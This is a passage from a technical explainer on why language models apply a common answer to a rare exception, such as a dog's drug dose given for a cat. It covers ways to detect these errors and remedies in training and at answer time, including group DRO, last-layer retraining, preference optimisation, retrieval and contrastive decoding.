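The methods so far need a collection of questions with known answers. Someone using a chatbot has a single answer and wants to know whether the model took account of the word "cat". In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang and colleagues propose hiding one word of the question at a time and measuring how the probabilities of possible answers change. If X is the full question, X′ is the question with the word masked and y is a possible answer, they calculate

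log [p(y|X) / p(y|X′)]

Suppose that a model asked about a cat gives the dog's dose a probability of 0.6 and the right answer for a cat 0.3. With "cat" masked, these become 0.9 and 0.05. The values, using natural logarithms, are

dog's answer: ln(0.6 / 0.9) = −0.41

cat's answer: ln(0.3 / 0.05) = +1.79

A negative value means that the word made the answer less likely, and a positive value means more likely. The word "cat" reduced the odds in favour of the dog's answer from 18:1 to 2:1, which was not enough to change the most likely answer. If the word had had no effect, both values would be zero.

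The researchers combine these values into a single indicator:

indicator = sum of the negative values + escape term

The escape term covers answers that are reasonably likely for the full question but not when the word is masked. The cut-off for "reasonably likely" is 1% of the most likely answer's probability. According to the paper, a positive indicator means the model has overlooked the word, and a negative one means it has not.

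This rule doesn't fit the example. Both answers stay above the cut-off, so the escape term is zero and the indicator is −0.41. The test doesn't flag an error, even though the model's most likely answer is the dog's dose. If the model ignored "cat" completely, the indicator would be zero, and the test wouldn't flag that either. Only the escape term can make the indicator positive, and an answer escapes only when the masked word has strongly affected its probability. In the 2024 version of the test, escaping answers lowered the score. Anyone using either version should first check whether a higher or lower score indicates the error, using questions where they know whether the model made it.

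In a 2025 paper, the indicator predicted errors by Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b with a modest accuracy of 18.1% to 53.3% on seven sets of questions. Asking the models in advance whether they were confident scored only 0 to 5.3% on the sets where it was tried. These figures may be the share of errors that each method caught, since they can't be the share of correct yes-or-no predictions on a balanced set of questions, where tossing a coin would score about 50%. If so, the number of false alarms also matters, and the paper doesn't give it.

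For the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues reported F1 scores of 42% to 84%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of errors that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A test for wrong answers can easily get a high F1 when most answers are wrong. On one set of questions about people, Llama-2-13b had an error rate of 86.1%, and the test's F1 was 67.5%. If both figures come from the same questions, flagging every answer as wrong would have scored 92.5%. Neither paper tested a model close to the leading ones of 2026.

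The values for individual answers may be more useful than the combined indicator, but a person still has to interpret them. If an owner asks how to clean a food bowl, masking "cat" should make no difference, since the answer is the same for a dog. A value near zero therefore points to an error only if the word ought to matter, and judging that usually requires knowing about the exception. The test can also miss a detail that appears more than once, because if the question mentions both a cat and her kittens, masking either word leaves the other as a clue.

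If a service doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking the question repeatedly. In the example above, the dog's dose would appear in about 12 of 20 answers with "cat" in the question and about 18 of 20 without it. This approach also suits models that reason before answering, because each repetition includes new reasoning. The comparison shows whether a word affects the answer, and some methods also use the masked version to change the answer.

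### Why confidence and agreement can mislead

A low probability for the model's own answer is another warning sign, and it takes less work to check. The dog's dose in the example has a probability of 0.6, so it would fail a rule that required 0.8. This check catches errors when the model splits its probability between two answers, but if the word "cat" has no effect on the output, the dog's dose might get a probability of 0.95 and pass.

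Asking the same question several times often measures how likely the model is to repeat an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If a model gives the dog's dose with a probability of 0.95 each time, ten independent answers will all give that dose about 60% of the time, and usually at least nine will, even though the dose is poisonous. In Jullien and colleagues' clinical study, the models' repeated replies similarly mostly agreed but were mostly marked wrong.

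*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) showed that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even to questions they can answer correctly, and that existing remedies do little to prevent such errors. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43% of wrong answers to these questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Most of the errors came with lower certainty, so a confidence check could have caught at least some of them. It would also have raised false alarms, because the models gave many right answers with low certainty.

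Zhang and colleagues found that agreement among a model's answers could even favour the wrong one. In one experiment, two models each generated several answers and chose the one most consistent with the rest. In 9 of 14 comparisons, this scored lower than taking the most likely next word at each step. They suggest that repetition may reinforce the bias towards common knowledge. If most of the answers give the dog's dose, the most consistent one is likely to give it too.

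Measuring agreement also requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers by meaning, and cites checks that found such sorting about 94% accurate on short factual questions. Medical advice is longer, and small differences matter more. "Half a tablet every 8 hours" and "half a tablet every 12 hours" look alike, but the first gives a 50% larger daily dose.

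### When the model declines to answer

A developer could have the model withhold low-confidence answers and refer the user to a vet or doctor instead. This should raise the average accuracy of the remaining answers, but it can lower accuracy for the group that most needs help. Suppose a model answers 100 cat questions, getting 60 right with a confidence of 0.7 and giving the answer that is correct for dogs to the other 40 with a confidence of 0.95. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8, it withholds all 60 right answers and keeps all 40 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the cat questions it answers falls from 60% to zero.

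*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found a milder version of this in real data. It used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually pointed to the right answer, and compared groups where the clue was right with groups where it was wrong. For photographs sorted by hair colour, accuracy on the group the model did worst on fell as the model declined to answer more cases, so the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

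On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, letting a model decline half the cases raised accuracy for every group, but least for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group rose from 65% to 75%, while the next worst rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups generally had disproportionately many confident errors. Their models did worse on these groups than a hypothetical model that gave the same overall numbers of right and wrong answers but abstained without regard to group.

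These models were image classifiers and BERT, an early language model trained to label text, so the size of the effect could be very different in a current chatbot. But the mechanism closely matches majority-answer errors, because the features a lookalike case shares with the majority are this kind of misleading clue. Models trained to perform about equally well on every group avoided most of the problem, and declining to answer then improved accuracy for all the groups.

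Declining to answer can also disadvantage a group whose cases make the model unsure. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that uncertainty concentrates in under-represented groups, so declining can widen existing gaps. A chatbot might decline 5% of questions about dogs and half of those about cats, yet be equally accurate on the questions it answers about each. Cat owners would get far less help, but testers would notice only if they recorded the share of questions answered for each animal as well as the accuracy.

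## Remedies in training

The most direct remedy is to show the model more of the rare case. In the earlier example of 990 statements about a dog's dose and 10 about a cat's, ignoring the species raised a model's loss by only 0.056 nats per statement. If developers include each cat statement 10 times, ignoring the species raises the loss by 0.31 nats. If they include each one 99 times, the two animals appear equally often and the increase reaches its maximum of 0.69. The first 90 extra copies therefore provide about two-fifths of the possible gain, and the rest requires another 890.

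*Resampling* shows the model the cat statements 10 or 99 times as often. *Reweighting* shows each statement once and multiplies the loss on the cat statements by 10 or 99, which has the same effect on average. Both methods require developers to know which statements belong to the rare group. A program can search for the word "cat", but it would have trouble finding every patient whose symptoms are unusual for their disease. Neither method adds any facts, so they can't help with an exception that the training text never mentions. A larger web crawl would probably keep the same imbalance, so developers would have to look for text about the exceptions.

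### Why reweighting can fail

Much of the founding research on these methods used classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on data in which a misleading clue usually pointed to the right label. One dataset had 4,795 training photographs of birds, with most water birds against water and most land birds against land. Only 56 showed a water bird on land. Another dataset labelled celebrities by hair colour, and few of the blond people were men. A third had pairs of sentences, which usually contradicted each other when they contained words such as "never".

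Ordinary training fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, but worst-group accuracy on new examples was 60.0% for birds, 41.1% for hair colour and 65.7% for sentences.

Reweighting has little effect on a network that can memorise its training set. Once it has memorised the 56 photographs, its loss on them is almost zero, and stays almost zero when multiplied by 50. The network may have learned to recognise those particular photographs without learning to ignore the background, but its training loss would be low either way.

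Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters much more heavily than usual or by stopping training early. With ordinary training, the heavier penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on birds from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every example and the common groups dominated the average loss. This matches the earlier finding that weight decay made knowledge overshadowing more frequent. The penalty helped only when the researchers also changed what the training minimised.

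### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Ordinary training minimises the average over all examples, so a rare group barely counts. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, however small it is. To do this, the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats the following update:

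1. Take a training example, and note its group g and the loss ℓ on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q sets how fast the weights change.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to q_g: θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_θ is the learning rate.

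Suppose that dogs and cats both start with a weight of 0.5, η_q is 0.1, and the example is a cat question with a loss of 2. The cat weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61. Dividing both weights by their new total of 1.11 gives 0.55 for cats and 0.45 for dogs. A dog question with a loss of 0.01 would have left the weights almost unchanged. The cat weight keeps growing as long as cat questions have a higher loss than dog questions.

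When Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with limits on memorisation, worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% for birds, 88.9% for hair colour and 77.7% for sentences. With fixed weights based on group size, accuracy was close to this on the photographs but reached only 64.8% on sentences, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Some groups are harder to learn than others, so a group's size alone is a poor guide to the weight it needs.

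Protecting the rare groups lowered average accuracy compared with ordinary training, by 3.5 percentage points for birds, 2.0 for hair colour and 1.4 for sentences. The researchers also gave small groups extra priority by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. A moderate value of C raised worst-group accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but a larger value improved accuracy on the small groups and reduced it on the large ones. Giving too much weight to exceptions can therefore make a model worse at common cases, at least in classifiers.

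A network that learns to look at the bird instead of the background can classify new images of water birds on land. But a model has to memorise the cat's dose, because no similar rule predicts it. Limits on memorisation that help with the birds could therefore make a model worse at isolated facts like this one.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the right feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by training a network on photographs in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photographs and 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to distinguish the birds, even though the background usually determined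 its answer.

Their method trains a network on all the data in the usual way, then replaces its last layer, which turns the internal features into a label. It trains the new layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group and keeps the rest of the network unchanged. Only the small set needs group labels. The table compares worst-group accuracy for several methods, using results that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled.

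| Method | Group labels needed | Birds | Hair colour | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | On validation data, to tune settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Training on an equal number from each group | On training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | On training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
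| Last-layer retraining | On validation data, which also trains the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Just Train Twice trains one model to find the examples it gets wrong, then gives those examples more weight when training a second.

Last-layer retraining seems suited to models that have learned an exception but don't use it. It can't help if the earlier layers never learned the relevant feature. This happened in an artificial test where a very simple clue always gave the right label and the true feature was much harder to learn. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but still leaves a model open to misleading clues. A chatbot's last layer scores every token in the vocabulary for every kind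 of text, so retraining it on a few hundred questions about doses could change much else that the model writes.

### Which imbalances these methods correct

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. When the methods had no group labels, last-layer retraining did best, with an average worst-group accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. Several methods did worse than ordinary training.

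Balancing the data used to train the last layer helped with some kinds of imbalance but not others. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the main problem was a misleading clue, and by 11.9 points where some labels were rare. It made no difference where some kinds of example were rare but the labels were not, and it slightly lowered accuracy on kinds of example missing from the training data. This suggests that rebalancing could help a veterinary chatbot answer a cat question that resembles many dog questions, but not a question about a species that its training text never covered.

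In the comparison, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision on their worst class, which means more false alarms. A chatbot that got better at warning cat owners about dangerous drugs might also warn them about safe ones.

One of the paper's most practical findings is that accuracy on the worst class is a good guide to when to stop training, and using it requires no group labels. On average over six datasets, stopping when worst-class accuracy was highest left worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best achievable, compared with 15 points when stopping at the highest overall accuracy.

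### Models that write free text

Group DRO is harder to apply to language models because their training text rarely has group labels, and because the loss on a free-text answer depends partly on how many ways it can be worded. A group whose answers vary widely in wording can still have a high loss when the model's answers are right, so group DRO would keep giving it more weight.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats each source of training data as a group. Its method keeps a running average of the loss on each source and adds a bonus for sources it hasn't used recently. It takes the next batch from the source with the highest total. The worst source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, depending on the type of training, so weights fixed in advance would soon have been out of date.

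In six main experiments, the method raised accuracy on the worst source by 1.4 to 7.0 percentage points over sampling the sources equally, and it outperformed every alternative in five of them. Average accuracy fell in three of the six. The one alternative that beat it trains a separate specialist model for each source and measures how far the main model falls short of the specialist. This also accounts for some sources being harder to predict, but it requires much more computation.

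These gains come from models with at most 9 billion parameters and from a few broad sources, such as mathematics and code. A collection of pet questions would count as one source, so its average would mostly hide the errors on cats.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this kind of training that needs no group labels. It groups mathematics questions by how often the model has recently solved them and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. In a small study on a standard mathematics benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. In the main experiments, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right rose by 5 to 7 percentage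 points.

This approach could help with exceptions that a model sometimes remembers to use. It would do little for an exception that the model always gets wrong, because training scores each attempt relative to the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a model gives the dog's dose in all four attempts at a cat question, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. Giving the question more weight then has no effect, much as reweighting has no effect on a photograph the model has memorised. A model that answers correctly one time in 20 would produce at least one right answer in only about 19% of sets of four attempts. The method also needs a program that can check answers, which is much easier to write for mathematics than for veterinary advice.

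### Adding exceptions to the training text

If a model never learned an exception, developers have to add it to the training data. The new statements should vary the drug's name, the order of the facts and the situation, because a model may not recall under one name what it learned under another. Some should describe an owner asking for a dose without mentioning any danger.

The number of exposures a model needs to learn a rare fact isn't fixed. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, a large model needed about 1,000 times as many relevant documents to roughly double its accuracy. But ordinary web documents like those in the study often mention a fact only in passing, so a model might need far fewer documents written deliberately to state the fact.

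The number of training statements an exception needs also depends on how much text supports the majority answer. In the 2024 overshadowing experiments, Llama-2-7B's error rate on invented event locations was 74.4% with 100 majority statements for each lookalike statement and 51.2% with 10. If real facts behaved the same way, writing ten statements about an exception instead of one would still leave about two-thirds of the errors.

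Training on contrasting pairs, built like those in a paired test, addresses the problem more directly. The majority and lookalike cases are equally common in these pairs, and their shared wording doesn't predict the answer, so the model can reduce its loss on them only by using the detail that distinguishes the two cases.

Developers can also train a model to prefer one answer over another. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a study of questions about EU financial rules that uses corrupted answers to build its training data, gives the standard loss for this method, direct preference optimisation:

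loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π_ref is that probability before this training began. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a change in these probabilities affects the loss. In the cat example, x is the question, y⁺ the warning and y⁻ the dog's dose.

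A lower loss doesn't guarantee a right answer. Suppose the model initially gives the dog's dose a probability of 0.90 and the warning 0.05, and the loss starts at 0.693. Training then halves the first probability to 0.45 and doubles the second to 0.10. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626, but the dog's dose is still 4.5 times as likely as the warning. The loss falls when the probabilities shift in the right direction, so developers need a paired test to see whether the model's answer has changed.

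To protect the common rule, the training data should also include the dog question, with the dog's dose preferred and the cat's warning rejected. As in a paired test, some pairs should have the same right answer for both animals. These precautions follow from how the loss works. The evidence that strengthening exceptions can harm common cases comes mostly from classifiers, and the size of the effect in a chatbot is still unclear.

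### Specialist training with opposite results

For PETQA, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned 14 open models on 6,076 questions from pet owners with vets' answers, 5,098 about dogs and 978 about cats. On text questions, the factuality score fell for 11 models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. The falls ranged from 0.012 to 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. Helpfulness fell for all 14, in one case from 4.87 to 2.88 out of 5.

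At the same time, every model's wording moved closer to the vets'. The researchers read 100 of one model's answers to image questions and found that fine-tuning had made them shorter, more generic and more cautious. The models seem to have learned the vets' writing style more than their knowledge.

Some of the decline in factuality scores could come from omissions rather than false statements, because a reply also loses points for leaving out facts that the vet gave. Suppose the vet's answer contains ten facts. A long reply with 14 facts, seven of them matching the vet's, scores 0.58. A short reply with five facts, four of them matching, scores 0.53, even though a much smaller share of its statements is unsupported. An omission could still harm an owner if the missing fact was a warning about cats.

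The training answers may also have contained errors. If their error rate matched the 15% the expert found in the test set, the models learned from about 900 wrong answers. Kim and colleagues don't report the effect of fine-tuning separately for dogs and cats, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning made majority-answer errors more or less common.

Specialist training improved RareSeek-R1, the rare-disease model. Yang and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering, and trained it in two stages. The first stage used 149,341 texts, about 300 times as much text as PETQA's training set. These were 48,852 hospital records, 35,722 entries from textbooks, guidelines and other references, 30,101 published case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. The second stage used 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. Clinicians wrote 500 of these,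 and another model generated the rest. GPT-4o screened the generated examples, and clinicians checked the doubtful ones.

The researchers gave the same training to several general and medical models to measure the effect of each stage. The first stage raised diagnostic accuracy by an average of 11.8% on records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, 9.6% on records from other hospitals and 4.4% on a public collection of symptom lists. The second stage added 9.5%, 7.9% and 3.9% on the same three sets.

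The two projects differ in what they trained the models to do and how they scored it, as well as in the amount of data. RareSeek-R1's training examples set out the reasoning that leads to a diagnosis, whereas the vets' answers in PETQA mostly gave brief advice. A diagnosis is also easier to score, because it can be checked against the patient's confirmed disease. Omitting a useful explanation would lower a PETQA score, but it wouldn't affect a diagnosis score.

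The diseases in RareSeek-R1's main tests may also have been fairly common in its training data. The hospital records used for training cover 263 diseases, with an average of 186 patients each, while the textbook and reference entries cover 6,820 diseases, with an average of five entries each. The two hospital tests cover 75 and 21 diseases. If most of these are among the 263, as seems likely, the tests provide little evidence of how the model handles diseases with few training examples. The smaller gains on the public collection, which covers many more diseases, are consistent with this, though the switch from full records to symptom lists could also explain them.

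The researchers made the synthetic cases to help with the rarest diseases, combining symptoms listed for a disease with unrelated ones chosen at random. They measured the first stage only as a whole, so it isn't clear how much these cases contributed. Random symptoms also don't train a model well to tell lookalikes apart, because a patient with a rare disease is most likely to be misdiagnosed when the symptoms resemble those of one particular common disease. Synthetic cases with those shared symptoms and the detail that separates the two diseases would be closer to contrasting pairs.

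The results also don't show whether the training weakened the common rule. All the hospital records used for training and all the test cases came from patients with rare diseases. A model could do well on such cases partly by learning that the answer is always a rare disease, which would produce many false alarms in an ordinary clinic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RareSeek-R1 has no explicit way to exclude common diseases. Testing it on patients with the common diseases that rare ones resemble would show how often it raises false alarms.

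## Remedies at the time of answering

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change its input and check its answers. Developers who can see the model's probabilities can also change how it picks each word. These remedies don't change the model's parameters, so they can't permanently weaken the common rule, though they can make individual answers worse.

### Looking up the exception

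*Retrieval* means searching a collection of documents and placing the best matches in the prompt. A retrieved passage stating that paracetamol poisons cats would supply that fact to a model that had never learned it or had failed to recall it.

The search often works by similarity of meaning. A program splits the documents into passages, turns each passage and the question into vectors, and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Lookalike cases are hard for this kind of search. "How much paracetamol can I give my limping cat?" closely resembles a passage about paracetamol for limping dogs, and may match it better than a passage about cats' liver enzymes. If a search ignored species altogether, and the collection held 99 relevant passages about dogs for each one about cats, six retrieved passages would include at least one about cats only about 6% of the time.

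For PETQA, the collection of Korean pet owners' questions, Kim and colleagues gave each model the six best-matching passages from an English reference book that vets commonly use. On text questions, factuality improved for 12 of 18 models, but the changes were tiny, ranging from −0.018 to +0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale and averaging about +0.001. On questions with images, 8 of 11 models improved, while Gemma-3-12B lost 0.033.

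Two of Gemma-3-12B's replies show how retrieval can help or harm. One owner asked about discharge on the diaper of a dog that seemed to be in heat. Without retrieval, the model took it for normal bleeding. When the prompt included passages about vaginal discharge, it raised the possibility of pyometra, a dangerous womb infection, which was also the vet's answer. Another owner asked about a pimple-like bump on the back of a chihuahua's neck. The model first suggested a skin tumour, as the vet had, but switched to a salivary cyst after the search returned a passage on that condition containing the words "cyst on the neck". Both animals were dogs, so neither these examples nor the overall results, which combine dogs and cats, show whether retrieval supplied the exceptions that cats need.

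A developer could restrict the search to documents about the right species, age group or disease, as long as the documents are labelled this way and the question specifies which one applies. The filter would also have to be strict. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) used a looser one in a system that answers vets' questions from published articles. A language model scored each article's relevance from 0 to 3, and the system kept those that scored 2 or 3. The instructions allowed a 2 for an article on the right condition in a different species, so an article about dogs could pass the filter for a question about a cat. This is understandable, because the collection may hold nothing closer for a ferret or a tortoise, but each passage given to the model then needs a clear label showing which animal it concerns. A second search for the exception, such as "paracetamol toxicity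 in cats", would also help and needs no labels.

Giving a model the right passage doesn't guarantee the right answer, as the Korean exam questions with competing rules showed. Older models could be especially bad at following a document that contradicted what they had learned in training. The NQ-Swap test takes a document that answers a question and replaces the answer with a different name. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat gave the substituted name only 8.5% of the time. Scoring required an exact match, so some failures may have been differences in wording.

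### Subtracting the majority answer

*Contrastive decoding* chooses the next word by comparing two probability distributions to subtract an unwanted bias. Zhang and colleagues' version, CoDA, first uses their masking test to look for a word that the model has given too little weight. It then scores each possible next word by the test's log ratio, ln [p(y|X) / p(y|X′)], and picks the word with the highest score. In the earlier example, the dog's dose scored −0.41 and the cat's answer +1.79, so CoDA picks the cat's answer, even though the model assigns the dog's dose twice the probability.

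The score measures how much the word "cat" raised an answer's probability, not how likely the answer is, so a poor answer can score highest. Suppose a third answer, wrong for both animals, has a probability of 0.07 with "cat" visible and 0.01 without it. Its score is ln 7, or 1.95, which is higher than the right answer's.

CoDA reduces this risk by ignoring any answer with less than 1% of the top answer's probability. If an answer passes this cut-off only when the word is visible, CoDA subtracts a larger, borrowed value instead of the answer's own masked probability. Subtracting that tiny probability would give the answer an enormous score. The cut-off also limits which answers CoDA can recover. In the example it is 0.006, so CoDA would have ignored the cat's answer if the model had given it a probability of 0.005.

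The table compares CoDA with other methods on five of the seven tests that Zhang and colleagues ran on Llama-2-7b-chat. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary answer | Written reasoning | Self-reflection | Most consistent answer | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayings with a changed ending (MemoTrap) | 28.8 | 30.1 | 34.7 | 27.6 | 41.9 |
| Translated sayings (MemoTrap) | 47.5 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 52.4 | 56.2 |
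| Documents with a swapped answer (NQ-Swap) | 8.5 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 65.0 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | not tested | 23.8 | 16.4 | 46.8 |

CoDA scored highest on all seven tests, for both this model and Mistral-7B. The paper's headline gains, each the largest on its collection, were 13.1 points on MemoTrap, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 27.9 on the researchers' own test. That last gain took Mistral-7B from 21.6% to 49.5% on random tokens, so about half of its answers were still wrong. Other gains were smaller, such as 5.5 points for Llama on MemoTrap's questions about the history of science. Zhang and colleagues also found that the right answer became harder to recover as the majority case grew more dominant.

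The side effects on general ability were small. Llama-2-7B's scores fell by 1.8 and 1.5 points on two of five standard tests and rose by 0.3 to 2.2 points on the other three.

CoDA is hard to use with current chatbots. It needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully reveal. It also masks one word at a time until it finds a neglected one, so a 30-word question could require 31 runs of the model before the answer begins. Zhang and colleagues tested two models from 2023, neither of which was trained to reason at length before answering. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it states a dose. If that reasoning has already led to the dog's dose, masking "cat" in the original question may barely change the answer.

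### Asking the model to reason, check or vote

Written reasoning helped in most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, especially on documents with a swapped answer. But it lowered scores on questions about when invented events happened, from 41.4% to 40.4% for Llama and from 39.5% to 37.0% for Mistral. This is probably because reasoning can help a model notice a condition in the prompt but cannot help it work out an arbitrary date.

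Self-reflection, in which the model reviewed several of its own answers and then wrote a new one, raised all 14 scores by 1.1 to 5.9 points. Choosing the most consistent of several answers, a form of majority voting, lowered most of the scores, probably because it reinforces the majority answer.

Reasoning had mixed effects on more recent models in PETQA. When Kim and colleagues turned it on for text questions, the replies moved slightly further from what the vets had written, with factuality falling from 0.514 to 0.502 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.530 to 0.504 for Qwen3-32B. Both models' helpfulness scores rose, from 3.75 to 4.53 out of 5 for Qwen3-8B. On questions with images, reasoning raised factuality by 0.023 for Qwen3-VL-8B and by 0.031 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

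The results for 2026 models on easy text questions were much more encouraging, with a large gain from raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, but those questions rarely depended on a specialist exception. Reasoning can prevent a wrong dose for a cat only if it leads the model to consider how cats differ. A prompt can tell the model to list what is unusual about the species or age group before it recommends a drug. Stating how a principle and its exception relate helped in the Korean exam study, but the researchers supplied that relationship, and here the model would have to recall it.

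### Listing the evidence for each diagnosis

A more elaborate approach makes the model compare the possible answers step by step. To reduce the errors that MedEinst measures, Chen and colleagues built a system called ECR-Agent around Qwen3-32B. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes five diagnoses. Separately, it lists the patient's findings and marks each one as present, absent or not mentioned.
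2. The system links these findings to the five diseases, using notes it has stored about each disease.
3. It searches medical databases for evidence that distinguishes the diseases from one another.
4. For each disease, it asks what findings the patient should have if that diagnosis were right. It rereads the case for any that are missing, and penalises the disease if it still can't find them.
5. The model makes the final diagnosis from its first impression, the evidence for each disease, and similar cases that it has stored.

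In the fourth and fifth steps, the system summarises the evidence for disease *d* as

S(d) = w_m × matches − w_c × conflicts − w_s × missing findings

where the three *w* terms are fixed weights. The next table compares ECR-Agent with the model alone and with two systems, MDAgent and DyLAN, in which several copies of the model discuss the case. The last three columns divide up the pairs whose ordinary version each system solved.

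| System | Ordinary cases solved | Altered version also solved | Trapped | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| MDAgent | 29.7% | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| DyLAN | 32.1% | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| ECR-Agent without stored experience | 55.5% | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| Full ECR-Agent | 69.5% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

Discussion between copies of the model barely reduced the trap rate and made ordinary diagnosis much worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that copies with the same bias tend to reinforce it.

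ECR-Agent lowered the trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8%, but nearly half of that drop was replaced by other wrong diagnoses. Among pairs whose ordinary version was solved, the share whose altered version was also solved rose only from 29% to 35%. The agent's stored experience did not contribute to that rise. Adding it raised accuracy on ordinary cases by 14 points and lowered the trap rate, but the share of altered cases solved went from 36% to 35%.

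These shares may understate the system's progress, because solving more ordinary cases probably brings harder pairs into the calculation. ECR-Agent solved both versions in 24.2% of all the pairs in the test, about twice the 11.9% the model solved alone.

Part of the gain may also come from familiarity with the kind of cases in the test. The system built up its stored experience by practising on 853 cases from a training collection that Chen and colleagues had made in the same way as the test. GPT-5 compared each diagnosis with the correct one and gave feedback for up to three rounds. The other systems didn't get this practice. A hospital's patients might not resemble the practice cases as closely as the test cases did.

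ECR-Agent's scoring formula also counts each finding as one match, although a finding with a likelihood ratio of 50 should count for much more than one with a ratio of 2. The formula has no term for how common a disease is, either. In the example of the young smoker with chest pain, the system counted the lack of a scan showing a collapsed lung as evidence against that diagnosis. But his account doesn't mention any scan, so this isn't evidence against a collapsed lung.

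### Asking for the deciding detail

None of these methods can supply the word "cat" when the owner has written only "my pet". The model or the software around it has to detect that the species is missing and ask for it. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested whether models request the information they need. They gave 32 models 20 complex cases of blood cancer, each divided into three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. In every round, a model could request test results and other details one at a time before it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

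The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Their average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the last. Some requested one or two items and then committed to an answer without the genetic results that should guide treatment.

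The consequences partly resemble majority-answer errors, because the models often named the right broad disease but missed what set the patient's case apart. In one case, 29 models gave a correct diagnosis in the first round, but 26 of them did not in the third. They typically recognised that the patient now had acute myeloid leukaemia but didn't give its full genetic classification. Some of this decline comes from the scoring, which required a more specific diagnosis in each round.

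Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation can't establish this, because a model that has more medical knowledge will probably also be better at choosing what to request. Giving the same models the complete record would show how much accuracy they lose by not requesting information.

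A model could explain its reasoning well without having asked enough questions. Among the 17 models whose full reasoning was available, 91% of explanations met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. The paper's abstract calls these scores unrelated to accuracy, but its results report a correlation of 0.56.

Asking for a species or an age should be easier than choosing among dozens of blood tests, since it takes only one short question. Models may still fail to ask, as the research agents did when they overlooked missing details in users' questions. The developer of a veterinary chatbot can avoid this by requiring owners to enter the animal's species, age and weight before the conversation starts, but a form can't list every symptom or test result that might decide the answer.

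### Fixed rules for dangerous exceptions

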